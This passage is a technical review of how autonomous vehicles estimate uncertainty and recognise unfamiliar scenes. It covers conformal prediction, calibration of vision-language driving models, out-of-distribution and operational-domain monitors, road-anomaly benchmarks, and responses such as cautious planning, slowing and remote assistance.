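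The weakness lies in how the network learns S. Training labels give the right class for each object but not the amount of evidence in the image, so they don't force S to be small for a three-wheeled cart that looks much like a car. An evidential network can therefore overestimate its evidence for the same reason that an ordinary network can be overconfident about a class.

### Conformal prediction

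Conformal prediction adds a margin with a statistical guarantee to the predictions of any trained model. Suppose a model predicts where nearby cars will be in six seconds. Engineers collect 999 recorded cases that the model did not train on, measure the model's error in metres for each case, and sort the errors. For 90% coverage, they use the 900th smallest error as the radius q. On the road, the system draws a circle of radius q around each predicted position.

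Coverage here means the share of cases in which the circle contains the true position. If the new case comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it ranks among the first 900 is therefore at least 90%. In general, for a permitted error rate δ,

P(new error ≤ q) ≥ 1 − δ

The guarantee holds regardless of how good the model is, but a bad model gets a large circle. The vehicle only has to store one number, so the method adds almost no computing load.

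The circle may be too large to help. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) applied the method to 49,787 recorded paths from nuScenes, using a simple baseline predictor that assumes each vehicle keeps its speed and heading. The 90% circle six seconds ahead had a radius of 24 metres, which would cover the full width of most streets. A planner that avoided every such circle could hardly move. A learned predictor should produce smaller circles, but the method cannot shrink them by itself.

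The guarantee is also an average, both over road situations and over possible calibration sets. If a tenth of cars turn, coverage could be 92.6% for cars that go straight and only 67% for cars that turn, and still average 90%. An unlucky set of calibration recordings also gives a radius that is too small. In 1,000 repetitions of the nuScenes test, coverage averaged 90.1%, but it reached 90% in only 55% of them. A stricter version that met the target in nearly every repetition needed a radius of 26 to 27 metres.

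Distribution shift removes the guarantee, because when new errors tend to be larger than the old ones, a new error is no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking. In the nuScenes test, a radius calibrated on cars driving straight covered only 66.9% of turning cars instead of 90%. Moving from Boston to Singapore made little difference. One car in ten had an error above 23.9 metres in one city and above 23.7 metres in the other. The manoeuvre mattered far more than the city for this predictor, but the opposite might be true for a camera model.

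Researchers have proposed several repairs:

- For covariate shift, *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes a method that gives each recorded case a weight, equal to how common such inputs are now divided by how common they were in the recordings. If snow is five times as common now, each snowy case counts five times. This does not work if the recordings contain no snow, or if the same scene now has a different meaning.
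- For gradual drift, the same paper describes giving recent errors more weight. The margin then adapts only after the change has begun to appear in the data.
- *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* sets a budget for the shift: every error may grow by up to η metres, and a share ρ of cases may change without limit. With η = 5 and ρ = 0.05, average coverage for turning cars rose to 90.5%, and the radius grew from 20 to 30 metres.

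The weakness of the last repair is that engineers must know roughly how bad the new condition will be before they can set the budget. The paper leaves estimating that budget from data as an open problem.

Using the predictions to control the car can also shift the data distribution. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) shows how a controller that responds to conformal margins changes the interactions between road users. For example, if the car keeps more distance, other drivers may pull in ahead of it more often than they did in the recordings. The paper proposes driving with the new margins, collecting new data, recalibrating, and repeating until the margins stop changing.

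The methods combine well when there is no distribution shift. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) added a conformal step to an ensemble and a dropout model that predict highway paths, and coverage for both moved close to the 95% target.

### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated?

The entropy split is exact as arithmetic. Researchers dispute whether its two terms measure what their names suggest.

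One line of evidence is that aleatoric and epistemic estimates tend to rise and fall together. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a 2024 benchmark that found a rank correlation of at least 0.88 between them on a standard set of small photographs. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, cites findings that aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic ones, and that epistemic estimates predicted disagreement among human labellers about as well as aleatoric ones. The paper concludes that the two cannot be separated exactly.

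The correlation alone doesn't show that a method fails to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. A pedestrian at night in fog is both hard to see and rare in the data, so two perfect estimates would also rise together. A better test is to change one kind of uncertainty and check that the estimate of the other doesn't change. *Not Just How Much, But Where* describes work in which no current method fully passed this test either, though ensembles came closest.

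Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in a different paper also titled *Position*, identify systematic bias in the model as a specific cause, because it leads the usual methods to overestimate aleatoric uncertainty and underestimate epistemic uncertainty. Suppose all four members of the pedestrian ensemble receive images shrunk so far that distant people and posts look alike. All four output 0.5, so the split counts the whole bit of uncertainty as aleatoric, even though a better model that used the full-resolution image could tell the person from the post.

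Part of the dispute is over how to define aleatoric uncertainty. *The Road to Safety* sets out two incompatible definitions. In one, it is the error that the best possible predictor would still make, which nobody can compute because nobody has that predictor. In the other, it is whatever the current model treats as irreducible, so it changes with the model. Wizgall, Tirpitz and Seiler (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, also find no universally accepted definition. They have released 13 partly synthetic datasets with known true probabilities, so researchers can check uncertainty estimates against the truth.

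There is also evidence that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can be separated with extra information. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) estimates epistemic uncertainty from ensemble variance and learns aleatoric uncertainty from disagreement among human labellers. The epistemic estimate was higher when the model was wrong, while the aleatoric estimate was nearly the same for right and wrong answers. The aleatoric estimate tracked human disagreement only where the dataset recorded it, so the method depends on several people labelling the same item.

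The dispute matters most to developers who use the epistemic estimate to choose training recordings. If the estimate mostly reflects ambiguity, they will collect many clips of ambiguous scenes, such as people hesitating at kerbs, that do little to improve the model.

### Vision-language and VLA models

A model that produces text can also state its confidence in words or numbers. In general-purpose vision-language models, this stated confidence often depends little on the reasoning that precedes it. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of an eight-billion-parameter model's written reasoning and compared the resulting confidence scores. In roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of cases, the model's confidence in what it had seen barely changed. That share was slightly higher after training meant to improve calibration.

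*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on driving questions, with glare, fog, motion blur or lens occlusion added to the images. One model was Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA's driving VLA, which can also answer questions in text. The table gives accuracy and ECE, in percent, on 1,117 questions about nuScenes scenes, such as how many objects are present.

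| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, glare | ECE, clean | ECE, glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 42.1 | 29.5 | 49.5 | 63.4 |
| Gemma 4 | 38.0 | 29.8 | 54.7 | 63.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 44.5 | 37.2 | 29.5 | 40.4 |
| DriveFusionQA | 35.3 | 36.4 | 23.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 50.0 | 45.1 | 19.1 | 21.9 |

Under glare, Qwen3.5's accuracy fell by 12.6 points, a loss of nearly a third of its correct answers, and its ECE rose by 13.9 points. If the model was overconfident throughout, which an ECE of this size makes likely, its average confidence barely changed, from about 92% on clean images to 93% under glare.

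Alpamayo had the lowest ECE of the five, but its uncertainty barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was 51.7% on the clean images and 56.6% on a set of questions from French driving-theory tests. A technique that strengthens relevant parts of the image raised its accuracy on the theory questions by 7.4 points but worsened its ECE, Brier score and AUROC.

These tests concern answers to questions, whereas a VLA drives by producing a trajectory. A model can be confident that there are two cyclists without being confident in its path around them. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) reports that the earlier Alpamayo 1 generates a single trajectory by default, which leaves no spread to measure. Engineers can make it generate several, but the spread would partly reflect the different acceptable ways to pass a parked van,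 for example, and not only the model's uncertainty. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) examines Alpamayo 1.5's trajectories in simulation, but it checks whether they match the model's written reasoning, which they can do even when the model has misread the scene.

Most research on uncertainty in VLA models concerns robot arms. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) and *VLAConf* (2026) estimate the probability that a robot will complete its task. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026), also about manipulation, warns that averaging uncertainty over a long task can hide a brief peak. That would matter in a car, where the only dangerous part of a trip may be the few seconds spent turning left across traffic.

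Two recent studies used LIBERO-10, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, retrained a VLA on successful and failed attempts so that its confidence in its own actions would predict failure. AUROC rose from 45%, slightly worse than chance, to 73%, while task success fell from 58% to 55%. Keller and colleagues left the model unchanged and measured how far each situation lay from the training demonstrations in the model's internal representation. This method performed about as well as a two-model ensemble and took as little as a fiftieth of the time to compute. But they found that the usual LIBERO-10 evaluation mainly rewards recognising which tasks have too few demonstrations. It is a much weaker test of recognising risky situations within one task, which a car that always performs the same task needs to do.

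The training data also differ. Godwin's method needs examples of failure. A simulated arm either completes its task or fails, and researchers can let it fail hundreds of times. A driving company has few real crashes to learn from, and a trip that ends safely may still have included a moment when the car's confidence was badly wrong.

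## How can a vehicle tell that a scene is unfamiliar?

Confidence scores do not cover missed objects or roads the vehicle should not be on, so developers can add runtime monitors, components that check during driving whether the system is still within its limits.

### Three kinds of check

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors into three types. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks whether the input is unlike the training data. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether the vehicle is outside the conditions it was designed to operate in. An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs that the model is getting the current input wrong.

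These checks can disagree. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside its ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training images may contain too few examples for the model to learn it. The model may also fail to learn a sign that appears often enough in the training images, because of the training settings engineers chose. In that case the vehicle is inside its ODD and the input is ordinary, so only a monitor aimed at model errors could catch the mistake.

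Disagreement can also produce needless alarms. A pedestrian in a carnival costume may be unlike anything in the training data, but the car may still detect a person and stop.

### Four ways to score novelty

An OOD detector scores how unusual an input is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Engineers can set the threshold using ordinary recordings, for instance so that 99% of them trigger no alarm. The methods differ mainly in how they compute the score.

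The cheapest source is the model's own output. If a classifier gives class k the probability pₖ, the score is

1 − max pₖ

A simple unfamiliarity score is one minus the probability the network assigns to its most likely class, so an object whose best class gets 40% scores 0.6. Many perception networks classify every pixel of an image, and applying the same formula to each pixel gives a heat map of regions that may be unfamiliar. The score fails when the network is overconfident. For example, a three-wheeled cart that gets 98% for "car" scores only 0.02.

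The energy score combines the raw class scores zₖ, which are the inputs to the softmax function, as log Σ e^zₖ. It can separate inputs that the softmax output cannot. For example, raw scores of (12, 2) and (2, −8) both have a gap of 10, so softmax gives the leading class 99.995% in each case, but log Σ e^zₖ is about 12 for the first and 2 for the second. This helps detect unfamiliar objects only if they produce lower raw scores than familiar ones.

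Another approach measures distance in the network's internal features, the lists of numbers that its middle layers compute for each input. Engineers record the features of the training examples and find the average μ and the covariance Σ for each class. The covariance describes how widely the features spread and how they vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new input x from the class is

d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

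Suppose the features of cars typically vary by 5 units in one direction and, independently, by 1 unit in another. An object 5 units from the average car has a distance of 1 if it differs only in the first direction, and 5 if it differs only in the second. The detector uses the distance to the nearest class.

A simpler version stores the lowest and highest value of each feature and raises an alarm when any feature of a new input falls outside its range. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, found that it helps to leave out training images that the network misclassifies, because these outliers widen the ranges. Their monitor then caught an average of 77% of the network's errors instead of 75%. All feature-based methods are limited because the network learned its features to tell known classes apart. If the number of wheels never helped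 with that, the cart's features may resemble those of cars.

Reconstruction methods train a network to compress ordinary road images into a short code and rebuild them. The unfamiliarity score is the difference between the original and rebuilt images, which should be large for things absent from the training images. But a network may rebuild a strange object quite well and ordinary foliage poorly. A related method predicts what the sensors will record next and measures the error, which can reveal a concept shift even when each image looks normal.

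A vision-language model can look for oddities using general knowledge from outside the driving data. In one version, software converts image regions and text descriptions into lists of numbers that are close together when the image and text match. A region that matches no description of a known road feature is suspect. Engineers can also ask a large model what looks out of place. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) object in *LARAD* that these models have no explicit representation of where things belong. For example, the words "traffic cone" describe both a harmless cone on the verge and a hazardous one in the lane.

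Dario and colleagues class the output and feature methods as model-scope monitors rather than OOD detectors, because either a strange input or the model's error on an ordinary one can trigger an alarm. Most of the literature uses the looser name "OOD detectors" for these methods.

### Monitoring the ODD

An ODD monitor needs a written definition of the domain that software can check scenes against. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) describes the usual representation, a space with one dimension for each operating condition. The current scene is a point in that space, and the monitor checks whether the point lies inside the permitted region.

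A hypothetical robotaxi might have an ODD that allows mapped city streets, visibility above 150 metres and rain below 5 millimetres an hour, with a lower speed limit in rain. The car can estimate rain from a windscreen sensor and a weather service, and visibility from the farthest distance at which its lidar detects known objects. Satellite positioning and the map give the road type, and the camera can confirm it. Because the speed limit depends on the rain, the monitor has to check speed and rain together.

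Software can check that the map is still valid by projecting the mapped lanes, kerbs and signs into the current view and measuring the mismatch. Painted lines a metre from their mapped position, or a row of cones across a mapped lane, suggest that the map is out of date. A feed of roadworks and closures can give the same warning before the car arrives. It would cover planned works, like those that Waymo's cars entered in Phoenix, but not works that nobody has reported.

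Some conditions change gradually, which gives the monitor time to respond. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes monitors that detect an approaching limit and switch the vehicle to a reduced mode before normal driving becomes unsafe. The robotaxi could slow down when visibility falls to 200 metres instead of waiting for 150.

Dario and colleagues point out that engineers can verify and certify rules of this kind. In their experiment on aircraft landing, the ODD required clear daylight without fog or rain, but the dataset didn't record weather, so the monitor checked only the aircraft's position and angle.

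On the road, cameras have to provide the missing information about many conditions, such as temporary signs and damaged surfaces. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, a Volkswagen-led team (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general vision-language models can recognise these conditions without special training. They collected ten images for each of 232 conditions. GPT-4o named the right condition in 40% of images when given a plain list of all the conditions. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro both reached 73% when given five separate prompts, each covering one group of conditions and asking for step-by-step reasoning.

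Ünal and colleagues consider 73% too low for a car to rely on, because a missed condition could let the system drive where it should not. They recommend the models for offline work, such as checking a route in advance. The images showed each condition clearly and mostly in daylight, so results on the road would probably be worse. Both models are more than a year old, though, and current ones may do better.

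### How often an alarm is right

Researchers usually report two measures for OOD detectors. AUROC, which the previous section used for errors, is here the probability that a randomly chosen novel input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. It does not depend on a threshold, but a car has to use one. The false-alarm rate at 95% detection, or FPR95, is the share of familiar inputs that trigger an alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95% of novel inputs.

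Neither measure takes account of how rare novel inputs are. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is novel, and a detector catches 95% of novel scenes with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Ten million scenes then include 1,000 novel ones, of which the detector catches 950. It also raises 499,950 false alarms on the 9,999,000 familiar scenes. The chance that an alarm is right is

P(novel | alarm) = (0.0001 × 0.95) / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0019

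or about 1 in 527. If each scene lasts a second, the car gets three false alarms a minute. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one familiar scene in 10,500.

Engineers can require an alarm to persist before the car reacts. However, false alarms are not independent from one second to the next, because an odd shadow that triggers the detector now will probably still be in view a second later. Three in a row will therefore occur more often than the 0.0125% of cases expected if they were independent.

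A flag from a detector this imprecise does not justify braking, but it can still help people find novel scenes in recordings. Novel scenes are 19 times as common among the flagged scenes as in the original stream, which saves a great deal of searching.

### Road-anomaly benchmarks

Road-anomaly benchmarks test whether a detector can mark the pixels of an unexpected object. SegmentMeIfYouCan, the best known, has one track for objects of unknown types and another for any obstacle on the road, familiar or not. Researchers report average precision (AP) as well as FPR95. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, and AP averages it over all detection rates. AP therefore drops when falsely flagged pixels outnumber the few anomalous ones.

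Scores on SegmentMeIfYouCan have risen quickly. In a comparison by Mu and colleagues, PEBAL, a detector from 2022, has an AP of 49.1% and an FPR95 of 40.8% on the anomaly track, while their own detector, LARAD, reaches 96.6% and 2.5%. On the obstacle track, the highest AP in the comparison is 95.3%, with an FPR95 of 0.07%.

Detector rankings vary a lot between benchmarks. The table gives AP and FPR95, in percent, for three recent detectors on SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly track, RoadAnomaly, and Lost & Found, which has many small obstacles.

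| Detector | SegmentMeIfYouCan | RoadAnomaly | Lost & Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNO (2024) | 96.3 / 2.0 | 88.5 / 7.4 | 74.8 / 2.7 |
| PixOOD (2026) | 68.9 / 54.3 | 96.4 / 4.3 | 93.6 / 0.5 |
| LARAD (2026) | 96.6 / 2.5 | 94.1 / 4.0 | 77.8 / 11.6 |

PixOOD has the highest AP on two of these benchmarks, but on SegmentMeIfYouCan it would have to flag more than half of all normal pixels to find 95% of the anomalous ones. A developer who tested it only on the other two benchmarks would not have discovered this.

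The older methods do much worse. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports an average precision on Lost & Found of 40.3% for the maximum softmax score and 56.6% for Mahalanobis distance, compared with 93.1% for its own detector.

The image benchmarks are also small. SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly track, for example, has 100 test images. *ClimaOoD* (2025) finds the existing datasets too limited to reflect real driving, and the early ones mostly show city scenes in clear weather. Newer benchmarks are harder. *DriveOSS* (2026) contains 52 real driving scenes, including night, rain and snow, and reports that unseen objects remain a major challenge for three-dimensional perception.

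Spotting the Unexpected (STU), another successor, requires a detector to find unexpected objects among individual lidar points. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) has the best results in a November 2026 comparison. It extends an existing lidar detector, LIDO, by adding relevant content from eight cameras to each patch of the lidar map. The camera information can shift a point's features by at most 10% of their size. Without this cap, AP fell by almost half and FPR95 rose to 78%. All figures below are percentages on STU's validation data.

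| Detector | AUROC | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ensemble | 93.3 | 2.7 | 29.7 |
| REL | 97.1 | 10.7 | 11.6 |
| LIDO | 95.1 | 27.5 | 34.9 |
| ReinSeg | 97.2 | 35.7 | 10.6 |

The ensemble in the table is the one with the highest AUROC; another ensemble had an AP of 6.9%. REL and ReinSeg have almost the same AUROC, but ReinSeg's AP is more than three times as high, so AUROC is a poor measure of performance on a target this rare.

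In the STU data, 87,499 of 193.9 million lidar points belong to anomalies, or about one in 2,200. To find 95% of them, ReinSeg also flags 20.55 million normal points, so only about one in 248 flagged points is an anomaly. With LIDO, it is about one in 813. Grouping neighbouring points into objects should remove many isolated errors. But these recordings come from a split meant for testing anomaly detection, and anomalies are presumably much rarer on ordinary roads.

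### Detectors tuned to known oddities

Real anomalies are scarce, so developers often make artificial ones by pasting objects from other photo collections into road scenes. Mu and colleagues argue that detectors trained this way learn to spot unusual texture. A rubbish bin or traffic cone in the lane has an ordinary texture, so the detector may classify it as normal even though the car could hit it.

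To address this, Mu and colleagues moved ordinary roadside objects onto the road, which gave them over 6,000 training images in which only the position is wrong. But LARAD does poorly on Lost & Found. They attribute this to its reliance on the layout of the scene, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles.

A detector can also mistake harmless things for obstacles when it is used in a new place. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) examined detectors trained on German streets and then used on Indian ones. All of them marked many harmless things as obstacles, especially at night. These observations come from sample images, so they do not show how often such errors occur.

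One way to avoid overfitting to a particular kind of anomaly is to train without artificial ones. The STU results partly support this approach. LIDO, which uses no outliers in training, has a much higher AP than REL, which uses synthetic ones, but at 95% detection it produces three times as many false alarms. The choice depends on whether the car needs a short list of likely hazards or needs to detect nearly every hazard.

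### What learning theory permits

A detector that learns only from familiar inputs needs assumptions about unfamiliar ones. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) proved that in some settings no algorithm can learn the task. One obstacle is overlap between familiar and novel inputs. If the same image can come from either source, no rule can label it correctly every time.

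Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can be impossible even when familiar and novel inputs don't overlap. Suppose the input is a single number and the training examples are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. These examples don't determine whether 0.5 is familiar, because infinitely many ways of dividing the number line into familiar and novel values fit them.

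This changes if we assume that every novel value is more than 0.15 away from every familiar one. Then 0.5 must be familiar, because it is only 0.1 from the familiar value 0.4. A detector can accept every value within 0.15 of a training example and reject the rest. It will never accept a novel value, but it will wrongly reject some familiar ones, perhaps 0.9, though fewer as the training data grow.

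Garov and Chaudhuri also show that if the familiar inputs lie within a region of limited size, then for any chosen accuracy, some fixed number of examples is enough. That number can be enormous. If ten examples cover the range of one measurement, covering every combination of twenty measurements at the same spacing could take 10²⁰ examples.

Fang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the conditions in their theorems may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri likewise suggest that detectors do well on benchmarks because the data have helpful properties. That is plausible for a benchmark whose designers chose clearly foreign objects, but unfamiliar objects on a road are not guaranteed to differ so clearly from familiar ones.

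### Unfamiliar does not mean dangerous

Even a perfect novelty detector would not reliably identify a network's errors. Guérin and colleagues simulated one by using the true labels of 27 test sets of small photographs, each with two networks. When the novel images showed new classes of object, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the networks' errors, because these occurred on familiar images. When the novelty came from blur, changed brightness or deliberate attacks, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct answers. For example, brightening the images lowered one network's accuracy from 94% to 80%, so rejecting all the brightened images would discard four correct answers for each wrong one.

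Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge monitors by whether they catch the model's errors. Dario and colleagues judged two monitors this way, using a network that finds runways in images from landing aircraft. By a strict standard for the position of the bounding box, the network made an error on 20.2% of the test images. The OOD monitor measured simple properties of the image, such as brightness and the number of edges, and the model-scope monitor used feature boxes. The table gives percentages of all images, except for the last column, which is calculated from their figures and gives the percentage of errors that a monitor would catch if it rejected the same number of images at random.

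| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Errors caught at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.9 | 4.1 |
| OOD | 4.1 | 15.0 | 3.9 |
| Model scope | 4.0 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 | 8.2 |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they rejected so many images that rejecting the same number at random would have caught nearly as many. Only the model-scope monitor was clearly better than chance. The monitors were deliberately simple, and better ones may exist, but the result shows that the number of errors caught is misleading without the number of images rejected.

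The monitors' ranking reversed on corrupted images. Under the strongest random noise, the network made errors on 81.6% of images. The model-scope monitor caught errors on only 4.7% of all images, probably because the noise also disturbed the features it relied on. The simple OOD monitor rejected every image. A check that does not depend on the driving model is therefore worth keeping, even if it predicts errors poorly in normal conditions.

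A vehicle can also find signs of failure by comparing parts of its system. In *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman describe monitors that raise an alarm when object detection and object tracking disagree. The Uber car in Tempe produced a similar signal when it kept changing its label for Elaine Herzberg. The method works only if enough outputs are right to expose the wrong ones, so it would miss an object that every part of the system overlooks.

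Developers can also train a monitor to predict failure directly. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained one for a VLA model that controls a simulated robot arm. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle reduced the arm's successes from 57 in 100 attempts to 17. Within the failed attempts, a monitor that used the model's internal activity separated the steps just before failure from earlier ones with an AUROC of 97.2%. The test reused the tasks and starting positions from the monitor's training, which probably raised its score. When the image shook instead, AUROC fell to 68.9%.

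With unaltered images, the monitor still gave an average of 3.3 warnings per attempt. Some of these may have been justified, because the arm failed 43 of its 100 attempts even with a clear view.

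## What should a vehicle do when it is uncertain?

A warning helps only if the vehicle can then do something safer than carry on. From least to most severe, it can choose a more cautious path, slow down, ask a remote operator for advice, hand control to a person in the car, or stop. Each of these responses can be dangerous in some places.

### A more cautious plan

In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) divided the problem into the three parts named in the title. No benchmark at the time tested all three for a model controlling a car, so they built one.

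Their method, robust imitative planning (RIP), starts from recordings of expert driving. A network learns to score any path by how likely an expert would be to drive it in the current scene. The score is the logarithm of a probability density, and higher is better. RIP trains several of these networks as an ensemble and searches for the path y that maximises either the worst score or the average score:

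worst case: minₖ log qₖ(y | x)

average: (1/K) Σₖ log qₖ(y | x)

Here x is the scene, qₖ is the k-th network and K is the number of networks. Another term rewards paths that end near the destination. The variance of a path's scores across the ensemble is the novelty signal.

Suppose a car trained only on ordinary junctions reaches a roundabout. Plan A drives straight across the central island, and plan B follows the curve. Three networks give the plans these invented scores:

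| Plan | Scores | Average | Worst | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1, −1, −10 | −4 | −10 | 18 |
| B | −5, −6, −5 | −5.33 | −6 | 0.22 |

Averaging selects A because two networks score it as normal driving. The worst-case rule selects B because B's lowest score is higher than the third network's score for A. Averaging can still reject a plan that only one network scores badly, but that score has to be lower. If the third network gave A −15, A's average would fall to −5.67 and both rules would select B. The worst-case rule has the opposite weakness, because one badly trained network can make it reject a good plan.

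The variance can also be misleading. RIP checks the variance of the plan it has chosen. A worst-case planner chooses B, whose variance is only 0.22, so it raises no alarm however much the networks disagree about A. That is reasonable if B is safe, but dangerous if the networks share an error about B.

Filos and colleagues first tested RIP on nuScenes recordings, where it had to predict a vehicle's path. In Boston, the error at the end of the path fell from 8.22 metres with a single network to 7.45 with the worst-case planner. In Singapore, it fell from 8.91 to 8.09. These gains of about 9% are weak evidence of how RIP performs in unfamiliar conditions, because Filos and colleagues did not control how the dataset was split and could not guarantee any distribution shift.

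They built the CARNOVEL benchmark to create this shift. Each model learns from an autopilot in one town of the CARLA driving simulator, then drives in kinds of places that the town lacks. The table gives the percentage of trips that reached the destination without a crash or traffic violation. The "best case" planner uses the same ensemble but goes by the highest score that any network gives. The last row shows a different model, which gets the true positions of everything from the simulator.

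| Planner | Abnormal turns | Busy town | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74.3 | 47.1 | 70.0 | 20.0 |
| Ensemble, best case | 68.6 | 50.9 | 75.0 | 6.0 |
| Ensemble, average | 84.3 | 64.5 | 97.5 | 38.0 |
| Ensemble, worst case | 87.1 | 62.7 | 87.5 | 42.0 |
| Model with true positions | 2.9 | 65.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 |

The improvement came from how the planner used the ensemble's disagreement, not from the ensemble alone, since the best-case planner did no better overall than a single network. The results do not show whether the average or the worst case is the better rule. The standard errors are also large, about 14 points for both rules on abnormal turns, so their lead over a single network there could be chance. Their leads on hills and roundabouts are more convincing.

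Even the best planner failed on 58% of roundabout trips. A pessimistic rule can reject a path that one network scores as very unlikely, but it cannot make the planner do something that none of the networks has learned. Filos and colleagues also tried having the planner choose from 64 stored paths instead of adjusting a path step by step. This was 20 times as fast and worked equally well in familiar scenes, but it did not work in unfamiliar ones.

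The detection test used 50 crashes for each method and looked at the uncertainty four seconds before impact, a window based on studies of drivers' reaction times. The ensemble's variance was a useful warning, but the single network's own score was not, even though one might expect a low score to mean an unfamiliar scene.

Their adaptive version, AdaRIP, requests help when the variance exceeds a threshold. An expert then supplies a path, the car follows it, and the networks train on the new example. On the tasks where RIP did worst, success rose with the number of examples. Filos and colleagues acknowledge that AdaRIP needs many examples and is prone to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills during new training. They set the threshold to allow a fixed share of missed alarms, which does not limit false alarms. The expert was CARLA's autopilot, which supplies a path immediately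 and serves only one car.

Later work changed several parts of this scheme. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco confirmed in a lane-keeping simulator that ensembles can give several seconds' warning, and Keller and colleagues found a signal that takes much less computation for VLA models that control robot arms. Other researchers tied a real vehicle's speed to its uncertainty or trained models to perform the fallback action.

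### Lower speed

Slowing down gives the car more time to collect evidence and shortens its stopping distance. With speed v, reaction time t and braking deceleration a, the stopping distance is

d = vt + v² / (2a)

A car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) needs 105 metres to stop, assuming a one-second delay and braking at 6 m/s². At 60% of that speed, it needs 45 metres. A car that is unsure about an object far ahead can therefore slow slightly, then speed up again if the object proves harmless.

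*Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues, 2025) puts this into practice on a small driverless racing car that follows tracks marked by cones. A neural network sorted camera images of the road ahead into seven classes: straight, or an easy, medium or hard turn to either side. The network can assign belief to a single class or to a set of classes, such as "medium or hard left". It classified 75.5% of 184 test images correctly, compared with 67.9% for an ordinary network (14 fewer images) and 56.5% for a Bayesian one.

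The car's controller scaled the planner's requested speed according to the entropy of the prediction. The car kept the full requested speed below an entropy of 2.2 and slowed to 90% of it between 2.2 and 2.3, 80% between 2.3 and 2.4, and 60% between 2.4 and 2.6. Above 2.6, the controller cut the throttle entirely.

On a regular track, the car followed the planner's request closely for about 35 seconds, then slowed at complex turns and at times nearly stopped. On a track with fallen and randomly placed cones, entropy was often above 2.6 between about 15 and 45 seconds, and the car repeatedly slowed almost to a stop. The experiment shows that uncertainty can control a real vehicle's speed, but Manchingal and colleagues report no crash rates or lap times, so it does not show that this prevents accidents.

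The thresholds are also lenient. Entropy over seven classes cannot exceed log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits, and the car would still be at full speed at 2.2 bits. The network would have about that much entropy if it spread its probability evenly over four or five classes.

Entropy also doesn't measure how bad a mistake would be. When the network mistook a hard right turn for a medium right, its average entropy was 2.45, which cuts the speed to 60%. When it mistook a hard right for an easy left, a far more dangerous error, the average was 2.31, which cuts the speed only to 80%. A better controller would weigh each possible class by the consequences of driving for the predicted class if that possible class were the true one.

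Lower speed is a hazard in fast traffic. A car that slows from 65 mph to 60% of that speed is going 39 mph, and vehicles still going 65 mph approach it from behind at 26 mph. Slowing also doesn't protect the car from hazards that are dangerous at any speed, such as the deep water that a Waymo car entered in April 2026. A controller that slows the car therefore needs a point at which it stops the car.

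### Remote assistance

A remote worker can help a car interpret an unusual scene without having to drive it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes how the company's staff respond to specific requests from a car rather than watching it continuously. The car can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 of these workers were on duty worldwide at any one time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

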